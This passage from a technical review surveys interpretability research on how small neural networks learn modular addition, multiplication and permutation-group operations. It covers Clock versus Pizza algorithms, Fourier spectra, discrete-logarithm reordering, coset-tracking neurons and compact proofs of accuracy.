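The Clock and Pizza formulas overlap heavily, so the second figure doesn't mean that the network is three-quarters Clock. The factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| has a mean of 2/π and a mean square of ½, so the Clock formula would explain (2/π)²/½, or 81%, of the variance in perfect Pizza logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports the same 0.81 when either formula is fitted to artificial logits generated by the other. A Clock fit in the seventies is therefore roughly what we would expect from a Pizza network. The five-term Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in Nanda and colleagues'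 network, which is more than it could have explained in pure Pizza logits.

Zhong and colleagues also devised two measures that don't require fitting a formula. One of them, gradient symmetry, compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the embeddings of a and b. They computed the cosine similarity of the two gradients for 100 random combinations of a, b and c, then took the average. A network whose output depends only on the sum of the embeddings must score 1. Under the ideal Clock formula, the gradients point at angles ω(c − b) and ω(c − a), so their similarity is cos(ω(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

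Distance irrelevance measures how much the logit of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b:

q = (average over d of the standard deviation among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

| | Uniform attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

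A low distance irrelevance is good evidence for Pizza, because the logit then varies with the difference between the inputs, as the formula requires. A high value is weaker evidence for Clock, because an ideal Clock network always gives the right answer the same logit, so both standard deviations are zero and their ratio is undefined. The 0.85 reflects the variation left over in a real network. The gradient score of 33% is also well above the zero of an ideal Clock.

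To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned and uniform attention in varying proportions and trained a new network for each mixture. At a fixed width of 128, the measures switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly as the share of learned attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Learned attention makes Clock more likely but doesn't guarantee it. After several tries with fully learned attention and a width of 1,024, they obtained a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetry of 0.995, which is Pizza by both measures.

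These results cover a minority of networks because Zhong and colleagues classified only those with almost perfectly circular embeddings. Such networks made up 34% of their one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. The others had embeddings that looked like lines or looping three-dimensional curves.

### A template that covers both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trace many of those odd shapes to plots that paired the wrong directions. They took the Fourier transform of each plotted direction and found that the curves appeared wherever the two directions were waves of different frequencies.

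Their main argument starts from single neurons. In the first layer, they say, the input to a neuron before ReLU is close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, both of the same frequency:

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ)

They call this a simple neuron. To compare neurons of different frequencies, they relabel the numbers. Suppose a neuron has frequency 17 modulo 59. Since 17 × 7 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59, adding 7 to a number moves it one place round this neuron's circle. If each number a gets the new label 17a mod 59, the numbers are in circle order and the neuron becomes a wave of frequency 1. After relabelling, neurons from both of Zhong and colleagues' networks and from a plain MLP look much the same. With a prime modulus, relabelling can turn any frequency into any other, so we can't infer a network's algorithm from the particular frequencies it uses.

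The circle also determines which numbers a neuron responds to similarly. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on, a set called a coset. Modulo 67, the wave no longer repeats exactly every 6 numbers, but adding 6 moves a number only one place out of 67 around the circle. If the wave is 1 at 0, it is 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12. McCracken and colleagues call numbers like these, which are close together on the neuron's circle, an approximate coset. They show that a simple neuron is active only on an approximate coset, which follows almost directly from the shape of a wave.

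They then compare the network's procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, the only number in both cosets. In their approximate version, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and adding up the logits picks out the number in all of them.

A logarithmic number of frequencies is enough for this. Suppose that m random frequencies each contribute cos(ω(a + b − c)) to the logit. The right answer scores m. A wrong answer scores a sum of m cosines that average roughly zero, and the chance that this sum comes close to m shrinks exponentially as m grows. There are n − 1 wrong answers to keep down, where n is the modulus, so m only has to grow in proportion to log n. McCracken and colleagues state that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability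 at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ ≈ 0.156 and ρ = ½ this reduces to m > ln n, so m must exceed 4.1 for a modulus of 59, 4.7 for 113 and 8.5 for 4,999. The constants are rough because the proof replaces each cosine with a parabola, which overstates how far the wrong answers' logits are below the correct answer's. The logarithmic growth doesn't depend on that step, and for prime moduli it also follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms. The model assumes Clock-like logits, without the factor that weakens Pizza's answers for nearly opposite inputs.

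McCracken and colleagues tested the template by training MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013, including primes, powers of two and numbers with many divisors. Logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of learned frequencies. They also trained networks with one to four layers over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten networks at each setting, and then replaced the neurons with fitted waves. All ten networks kept perfect accuracy in a large share of the settings. First-layer neurons needed only a wave in a plus a wave in b, but the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

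An MLP with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs doesn't follow the logarithmic rule. It learns every available frequency, about n/2 of them. With a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer, it learns only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

The link between the networks' algorithm and the Chinese remainder theorem is also loose. In 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, frequencies that produce exact cosets were more common than others, which has been presented as strong evidence for the link. But in MLPs trained from 100,000 random seeds modulo 91, every frequency appeared about equally often, including those tied to the divisors 7 and 13, which the theorem would use. The result was the same with the prime modulus 89.

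### Discs and tori

The simple-neuron formula leaves the phases φ and ψ open. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, show how much depends on them. If every neuron of a given frequency has φ = ψ, its input is

(cos ωa + cos ωb) cos φ − (sin ωa + sin ωb) sin φ

The input to these neurons then depends on only two numbers, twice the coordinates of the midpoint. Plotted for all input pairs, these numbers fill a disc. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the input depends on four separate numbers, the cosine and sine of each input's angle. These preserve the positions of both a and b on their circles, so the points form a torus, the surface of a ring.

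Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked for these shapes in four designs, all trained modulo 59: the transformers with uniform and with learned attention, an MLP that adds the two embeddings, and an MLP that concatenates them. For the transformers, they downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks and examined one group of neurons in each. In both groups, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. An ideal Clock would have produced a circle, because it maps all pairs with the same sum to the same point. The MLP with concatenated embeddings needed four dimensions, each capturing about 25% of the variation, as a torus does.

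They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded the input pair that activates each neuron most. For a neuron with equal phases, this pair has a = b. The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy between designs, a distance that is near zero when two samples come from the same distribution. It also gives Zhong and colleagues' two measures, with gradient symmetry now computed over all 59³ combinations of a, b and c.

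| Designs compared | Location of peaks | Gradient symmetry | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Uniform attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Learned attention and joined embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Uniform attention and joined embeddings | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
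| Added and joined embeddings | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two kinds of transformer are the closest pair in every column, which supports the claim that they differ less than the names Clock and Pizza suggest. All the differences are still statistically significant, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label the 0.775 for gradient symmetry "very strong". But many networks overlap on these measures, so neither measure is always enough to determine which kind of attention a network has.

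They also counted the holes in each layer's representation in another set of networks with one to three layers, 100 of each type. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. Both kinds of transformer mostly had a disc in the first layer and a disc or a circle after that. The joined-embedding MLP went directly from a torus to a circle.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock representation doesn't occur naturally, and that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle in different ways. Their theorem doesn't establish this conclusion on its own, because it assumes simple neurons, whose inputs contain no products of waves, and a Clock representation consists of such products. The conclusion therefore depends on the measurements. The disc in Zhong and colleagues' own Clock network is stronger evidence than the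 large sample of 703 networks, because those networks had far weaker weight decay than the original ones, and training settings may affect which solution a network finds.

### Where the two sides differ

Part of the dispute over neurons comes from measuring them at different points. Nanda and colleagues fitted degree-two polynomials, which include products of waves, to the neurons' activations after ReLU. McCracken and colleagues fitted sums of single waves to the neurons' inputs before ReLU. Applying ReLU to a sum of waves creates products of waves, so both fits can be good for the same neuron.

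Attention sometimes delivers products to the neurons, so simple neurons, though common, are not universal. Nanda and colleagues traced products to two of the four attention heads in their model, and Kim and colleagues found them in their diffusion model. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who describe attention as a weak nonlinearity, found a few neurons in networks with learned attention whose input contained a wave in the sum.

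It is less clear how much the products contribute. McCracken and colleagues' substitution removes them from the first layer, and accuracy often stays perfect, so in those networks the right answers don't depend on them. But accuracy can miss smaller effects, as Rangamani's removals of single frequencies showed. Measuring the loss after the substitution would show whether the products widen the margin.

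Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, tested for multiplication more directly in Nanda and colleagues' published network. When points on a circle are treated as complex numbers, multiplying them adds their angles. Ideal multiplication would rotate and rescale a small circle of inputs but keep it a circle. Fuentes and colleagues varied one input slightly in the plane of each key frequency and tracked the MLP's contribution to the logits at that frequency. Small circles became ellipses, typically 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as they were wide. The map also reversed orientation, as a mirror does, at between 1% and 21% of the tested points, depending on the frequency. At frequency 14, all the reversals were at or next to pairs of opposite inputs, where averaging breaks down.

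This rules out literal multiplication in that part of the network, but it doesn't show that the network runs the Pizza algorithm. The Pizza formula does predict ellipses exactly twice as long as wide, since it doubles the midpoint's angle without changing its length. But the test uses points off the circle, which the network never receives as inputs, and at real inputs the Clock formula fits this network's logits better than it would if the network ran Pizza. The network may well combine some multiplication in its attention with some averaging.

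The rest of the disagreement is about how finely to describe an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues treat an algorithm as a strategy for the whole network, and they compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. At that level the two are the same, since both use a few frequencies to rule out wrong answers. Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by the pattern in its logits. They prove that the factor cos(ω(a − b)/2) appears whenever a network combines the waves of a and b symmetrically and linearly, so many different circuits count as Pizza. Anyone who wants to know where a network will fail needs this finer description, because it predicts that the network's confidence will be lowest when the inputs are nearly opposite, which the broad template doesn't.

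### What a power spectrum can't decide

A power spectrum discards the phases, which are the only difference between a disc and a torus. The phases also determine whether the neurons' contributions add up or cancel. In the network that He and colleagues studied, where both inputs use the same weights, the phase of each neuron's outgoing wave is twice the phase of its incoming wave. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines networks with separate weights for the two inputs. In these networks, each neuron's two incoming phases are independent and evenly spread, and the outgoing phase is their sum. Assigning the outgoing phases at random would leave every neuron's power spectrum unchanged, but the contributions would largely cancel and the network would stop working.

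When many neurons with independent phases act together, every term that depends on a − b averages out, and the logits become a multiple of cos(ω(a + b − c)). A network with a torus therefore produces Clock logits without any attention and without multiplying waves before the ReLU.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* uses fully connected networks that receive the two one-hot vectors joined end to end. Their distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in the main runs. Adding Pizza terms to the Clock formula improved the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits. These results rule out Pizza, but they can't distinguish a Clock that multiplies from a torus, the expected result for this design.

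| | Clock by multiplication | Disc (Pizza) | Torus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks in the embedding spectrum | a few | a few | a few |
| Input to first-layer neurons | products of waves | sums, two dimensions | sums, four dimensions |
| Right answer's logit depends on a − b | no | yes | no |
| Gradient symmetry | low | high | low |

A spectrum of the logits over both inputs is more informative than a spectrum of the embeddings. Writing the Pizza factor as a sum of waves gives

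|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos(ω(a − b)) − …

Multiplying the second term by cos(ω(a + b − c)) produces two more waves, cos(ω(2a − c)) and cos(ω(2b − c)), each a third as strong as the main one. They raise the logits of the wrong answers 2a and 2b, the same runners-up that He and colleagues derived for their idealised network. A multiplying Clock or a torus doesn't produce these waves.

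## Multiplication, permutations and the choice of basis

The ordinary Fourier transform suits modular addition because repeatedly adding 1 goes through the numbers in their usual order. Other operations relate the same numbers differently, so a simple periodic pattern can be hard to see when the numbers are in that order.

### Turning multiplication into addition

For any prime p, there is a number, called a generator, whose powers modulo p include every number except 0. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is a generator, and its powers are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it from the generator.

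| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying two powers of 3 modulo 7 adds their exponents modulo 6, because the powers repeat after six steps. For example, 4 × 5 = 6 (mod 7). The exponents of 4 and 5 happen to be 4 and 5 as well, since 3⁴ = 4 and 3⁵ = 5 (mod 7). They add to 4 + 5 = 3 (mod 6), which is the exponent of 6, since 3³ = 6 (mod 7).

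Without 0, multiplication modulo p is therefore addition modulo p − 1 with different labels. One-hot inputs don't encode the order of the numbers, so a network could learn multiplication the same way it learns addition, using waves in the discrete logarithm instead of the number itself.

Those waves are invisible in the usual order. Take a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle over the exponents 0 to 5. In exponent order, the cosine has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. Listed for the numbers 1 to 6, the same values read 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1. The combined power of the two waves is:

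| Order of the inputs | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By discrete logarithm (six points) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| By number (seven points, with the value 0 at 0) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The second row is exactly flat, and the same happens for every prime. The sums involved are called Gauss sums, and number theorists have proved that they all have the same size. So a pure wave in one order has a flat spectrum in the other, the same as a one-hot vector's.

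### Flat spectra and hidden peaks

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97 and took the ordinary Fourier transform of the models' weights. The weights had a few strong frequencies for addition, while for multiplication both the embeddings and the output weights used all frequencies equally, with much stronger cosine than sine components.

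Waves in the discrete logarithm would explain the flatness. The excess of cosines has two possible sources, which Furuta and colleagues did not separate. The first is the number 0, which needs its own embedding because 0 times anything is 0. A function that singles out 0 has the same cosine component at every frequency and no sine component. The second is waves of even frequency in the discrete logarithm. These have the same value at a and −a, so their ordinary Fourier transform contains only cosines.

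Reordering was in use before anyone applied it to a transformer's spectrum. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, reported that small networks could learn products but found no formula for their weights. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, gave a formula that uses waves in the discrete logarithm and a separate neuron for 0. They also trained a network of 500 neurons on half the multiplication table modulo 97. When they reordered its weights, they found that its neurons became periodic as the network learned to generalise.

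*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) found the same hidden order modulo 61. It examined a matrix of correlations between the first-layer weights of each pair of input numbers. Sorting the rows and columns by discrete logarithm revealed a circulant pattern, in which each entry depends only on how far apart its two numbers are in that cyclic order. The Fourier transform breaks any such matrix into separate frequencies. The pattern also appeared in kernel machines, which use neither neurons nor gradient descent.

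They then tested whether the order helps a network learn. Before training, they multiplied the one-hot inputs by a random circulant matrix, arranged by discrete logarithm for the multiplication task. With 17.5% of the table as training data, networks with these inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs. Networks with plain one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000 epochs. The order therefore helps, but a network trained on plain inputs could still solve the task without using it.

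In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, published in June 2026, Nguyen repeated Nanda and colleagues' set-up modulo 113 with multiplication in place of addition, leaving out 0. The paper attributes dense spectra to both Furuta's and Doshi's teams, although Doshi's had already reordered its weights. Its own contribution is a direct comparison of the two orders in one transformer:

| | By number | By discrete logarithm |
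|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's power at its strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The four peaks are at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. A different generator would have changed these numbers but not how many peaks there are. Nguyen found similarly sparse spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. For 113, about 80% of random seeds produced such a spectrum, and the paper doesn't describe what the remaining networks learned.

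It also reports no ablations and does not fit the predicted formula to the logits, so it shows that the pattern is present but not that the network depends on it. The frequencies suggest a test. Three of the four are even, and a wave of even frequency has the same value for c and for 113 − c, so only frequency 47 distinguishes those two answers. Suppose the network computes its answers from these four waves and the correct answer is 6. Removing frequency 47 from the logits should then make 6 and 107 indistinguishable, while both should still have higher logits than every other answer.

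An experiment by Furuta and colleagues comes closer to testing the mechanism. They trained a network on one operation, froze everything except its embedding and output matrices, and trained those two on another operation. Networks learned addition faster with the frozen interior of a multiplication network, and could learn multiplication with the frozen interior of an addition network. Moving frozen embeddings between the two operations hindered learning. We would expect these results if both networks add angles in the same way and differ only in how they place the numbers on circles. But the test isn't very reliable, since the interior of a subtraction network could not be reused even for subtraction.

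The order of the inputs also affects when a network appears to become organised. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 60 two-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113. To measure organisation, the paper averages each neuron's activation over all inputs with the same answer, finds the neuron's strongest frequency, and scores how many neurons share a frequency. The same activations were scored in three different orders, and in all 60 networks the score reached a fixed threshold first in discrete-log order.

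Even untrained networks score higher in the discrete-log order, which explains part of its lead. When Sivasankar required an equal rise from each order's starting level, the discrete-log order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime. Modulo 97, it crossed the fixed threshold before the network generalised in all 20 runs, compared with three runs for the usual order and none for random orders. Someone who looked only at the usual order would have concluded that the structure mostly appears after generalisation.

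### Polynomials

Furuta and colleagues also studied more complicated formulas and described several of the spectra as superpositions of the patterns for addition and multiplication. For a² + b², the spectrum of the embedding was flat and dominated by cosines, as in multiplication, while that of the output weights was sparse, as in addition. Waves in a² would produce both patterns. Their ordinary spectrum is flat, by another result about Gauss sums, and contains only cosines because a and −a have the same square. The output weights then handle only a sum, for which the usual order works.

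The formula ab + a + b gave results similar to those for multiplication, but with sines as well as cosines. It equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, so it is multiplication with every number shifted by one, and a shift turns cosines into mixtures of cosines and sines. In both cases, a pattern that looks like a mixture of two algorithms may come from one addition algorithm with relabelled inputs.

No clear pattern emerged for a² + ab + b². The embedding was not sparse, and the logits had little structure beyond a constant. The network didn't generalise when trained on the usual 30% of the table, so there may have been no general algorithm to find. Training from scratch needed 80% of the table for this formula and 90% for a³ + ab, and never succeeded with a³ + ab² + b.

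Furuta and colleagues call such formulas non-factorizable, meaning they are not built from powers of a + b or a − b. Some of these formulas still factor in the ordinary sense. Modulo 97, for example, a² + ab + b² equals (a − 35b)(a − 61b), but each factor mixes a and b, so a network would have to compute two different sums and then multiply them.

Doshi and colleagues propose a more exact rule. They conjecture that standard networks can learn a formula if it has the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), which means relabelling each input, adding once and relabelling the result. Multiplication has this form, with the discrete logarithm as g₁ and g₂. To test the rule, they compared formulas that fit it with versions that one extra term had spoiled, training on half the table modulo 97:

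| Formula | Test accuracy | Extra term | Test accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4a + b²)³ | 100% | + ab | 2.27% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ | 100% | − a² | 3.93% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² | 100% | − b | 72.32% |

The last figure is a partial exception, although the same formula with the extra term scored only 2.64% modulo 23. No one has proved the rule. It applies only to what networks learn through training, since Doshi and colleagues also built deeper networks by hand that computed several "unlearnable" polynomials with 100% accuracy.

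### Fourier analysis for permutations

Some operations can't be turned into addition around a circle by relabelling. Two rearrangements of the same objects, for example, can give different results depending on which is done first, while order never matters in addition. Mathematicians study such operations as groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements and in which every element can be undone.

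A small example is the group of the six permutations of three objects. Put objects 1, 2 and 3 at the corners of an equilateral triangle, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and a 2 × 2 matrix describes it. With rows separated by semicolons, the rotation by 120 degrees and the swap of objects 2 and 3 are

R = (−0.5, −0.87; 0.87, −0.5) and F = (1, 0; 0, −1).

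Multiplying the matrices combines the permutations, and the order matters:

RF = (−0.5, 0.87; 0.87, 0.5), while FR = (−0.5, −0.87; −0.87, 0.5).

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that the matrices multiply in the same way as the elements combine. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. The permutations of three objects have three irreducible representations: the 2 × 2 matrices; the trivial representation, which assigns 1 to every permutation; and the sign representation, which assigns 1 to the rotations and −1 to the swaps. Together they contain 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 numbers for each permutation. There are also six permutations, so a transform based on these representations loses no information.

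Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, describe irreducible representations as matrix-valued harmonics. For each representation, the Fourier transform of a function f on the group is the sum of the elements' transposed matrices, each multiplied by the value of f at that element. If the matrices are d × d, the power in the representation is the sum of the squared entries of the resulting matrix, multiplied by d and divided by the number of group elements. In modular addition, the representation for frequency k maps the element a to a rotation by the angle ωₖa, which gives back the ordinary cosines and sines.

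| Function of the permutation | Trivial | Sign | 2 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot vector for one permutation | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 if object 1 stays in place, otherwise 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Top-left entry of the matrix | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The second and third functions differ only in scale and in a constant, which the trivial representation records. The top-left entry is the horizontal position of the corner that object 1 moves to, which is 1 if the object stays in place and −0.5 otherwise. A neuron with this spectrum might be storing part of a matrix or recording where one object goes.

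The permutations that send object 1 to the same place form a coset. McCracken and colleagues described the counterpart on a circle, the approximate cosets in modular addition.

### Multiplying matrices or recording cosets

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that networks learn a group's operation by multiplying representation matrices. In their account, the embeddings store the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), and the neurons multiply them to obtain ρ(ab). The output layer then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. If c is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the trace is 2cos(ωₖ(a + b − c)), so the algorithm Nanda and colleagues found is a special case.

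Their main test used the 120 permutations of five objects and a network with one layer of 128 neurons and separate embeddings for a and b. The network relied almost entirely on two representations, the sign and a set of 4 × 4 matrices called the standard representation. The traces of these representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The representations themselves explained nearly all the variance in the embeddings, which used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix. Seven neurons used the sign, 119 used the standard representation, and two were always off.

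Chughtai and colleagues also ran ablations on the network, which had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss to 7.55, higher than the 4.79 from guessing uniformly among the 120 answers. Removing the parts that corresponded to ρ(a) and ρ(b) alone made no difference. A change of basis recovered the standard matrices from the neurons with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

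They found similar results in seven groups, with both this design and transformers, but the representations the networks learned varied between random seeds. Across 50 runs on permutations of five objects, networks learned the sign and standard representations most often, and none learned the six-dimensional one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still discover only after training which representations it selects.

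Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups (smaller groups inside the full group), 156 for five objects and 1,455 for six, for one whose cosets matched the neuron's behaviour. They scored each match by adding up the variance of the neuron's input within each coset and dividing by the input's overall variance, so a neuron whose input is constant on every coset scores 0. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and most of these scored below 10⁻⁶.

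One of their examples shows how such neurons can work without multiplying matrices. The neuron helps to determine whether a combined permutation moves the object in position 5 to position 1. The right-hand permutation acts first and moves the object from 5 to some position i. The left-hand permutation must then move it from i to 1. Each permutation contributes a value to the neuron's input:

| Position i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
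|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand permutation moves 5 to i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Left-hand permutation moves i to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two values cancel exactly when the positions match, so an input of zero means the object ends up in position 1. ReLU also turns negative inputs into zero, so a zero output from one neuron is ambiguous, but a second neuron with the opposite signs resolves this. With five starting positions and five final ones, 25 such tests identify the permutation.

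Stander and colleagues accept that the weights and activations concentrate on a few irreducible representations, but they attribute this to cosets. If the logit of c counts the objects that ab and c send to the same place, it equals the trace of abc⁻¹ in the standard representation plus 1. A mechanism based on cosets and one based on representations would therefore explain the same share of the logits' variance.

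The embeddings and the recovered matrices also don't show whether the network multiplies matrices or uses cosets. The 25 yes-or-no facts about which object goes where, once their averages are subtracted, span the same 16-dimensional space as the entries of the standard matrices. A change of basis can therefore turn this coset information into those matrices, even if the network never multiplied any.

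To test their account, Stander and colleagues altered the 128 five-object networks in several ways:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | about 22.4 |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

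They also removed every neuron with a coset score of 1 or more, which left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks.

The improvement with the absolute value fits their account, because taking |x| makes each neuron an exact test for zero. They think matrix multiplication doesn't predict the improvement, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part is the sum of a term that depends on a and a term that depends on b, so it can't identify their combination. Switching to |x| removes this part and doubles the useful one, which should make a network more confident under either mechanism.

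The neurons' inputs are stronger evidence for cosets. An arbitrary mixture of matrix entries would take a different value for almost every permutation, but these inputs take only a few values. The output weights also follow the cosets. Their correlation averages 81.4% between neurons that track the same coset and −0.2% between neurons that track different subgroups of the same kind, even though these often share a representation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later proposed a circuit that reconciles the two accounts.

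### Finding the basis without knowing the task

All of these analyses started from a known operation. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026), which looks for group structure in small networks, acknowledges that its experiments avoid "the main technical challenge" of knowing what to look for. Even knowing the group may not be enough. For the symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon, Sivasankar's measure left out one-dimensional representations, which held about half of the networks' power. The group's own basis then lost its advantage once every order had to show an equal rise.

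Trying every possible order of the inputs would not solve the problem, because there are far too many and the search would find meaningless patterns. Any neuron's values can be sorted to rise and then fall smoothly, which puts most of their power at a low frequency. A discovered order is convincing only if many neurons share it or if it predicts something that wasn't used to find it.

Some methods can find structure without a Fourier basis chosen in advance. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the embeddings for six modular operations and found roughly circular arrangements. If the numbers in a multiplication network form a clean ring, their order around it could reveal the relabelling.

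In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) used the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares these gradients for every pair of inputs, and its leading eigenvectors are the patterns the gradients share most strongly. In a network trained to add *a* and *b* modulo 29, the leading 56 eigenvectors contained almost the whole space of waves in *a*, scoring 27.54 out of a possible 28, while random directions scored 1.83. The next 56 matched waves in *a* + *b* almost as well.

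This method finds a space without being given a Fourier basis, but Lin identified that space by comparing it with waves already known to be there. The space matched waves in the separate inputs even before training, so that match is weak evidence of what the network learned. The match with waves in a + b, however, grew during training. The arithmetic experiments covered only addition, for which the right basis was already known.

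Marchetti and colleagues recovered a group's multiplication table from the weights of a trained network. They trained the network to give the same output for a signal before and after an unknown group element rearranged it. They proved that, under certain conditions, the weights W(g) of such a network must form the group's Fourier transform. To find the product of g and h, the analyst multiplies W(g) and W(h) and looks for the element whose weights are closest to the result. Repeating this for all pairs gives the full table.

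The method produced correct tables for a cyclic group of six elements, a commutative group of eight and the permutations of three objects. It usually still worked when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.5 to the training data. But it requires a specially designed network with complex-valued weights, trained to ignore the group's action rather than to compute its products. The researchers also set the number and sizes of the matrices to match the group's irreducible representations, so they had to supply part of the answer in advance.

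## Turning an explanation into a proof about accuracy

Spectra and ablations did not settle whether networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices or by tracking cosets. A stricter test is to use each explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, using less computation than it would take to run the network on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

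### Length against tightness

A compact proof combines a program that computes a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. The argument is written once, and running the program on a particular network completes the proof. Gross and colleagues therefore measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run. They measure its tightness by dividing the bound by the true accuracy.

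Some proofs about a network's accuracy require no understanding of the network. A program that always returns 0 gives a valid but useless lower bound, which researchers call vacuous. A program that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most compute. In *40*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025), Gross described the proofs in between. Running half the inputs and counting the rest as wrong proves an accuracy of up to 50%, and the bound rises linearly with the number of inputs checked. An explanation has to prove a higher bound than this with the same compute, counting only the time needed to check the proof, not the time spent finding it.

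Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separate paths for attention and copying | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
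| Also the way attention grows with a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times cheaper than the first and loses less than five percentage points.

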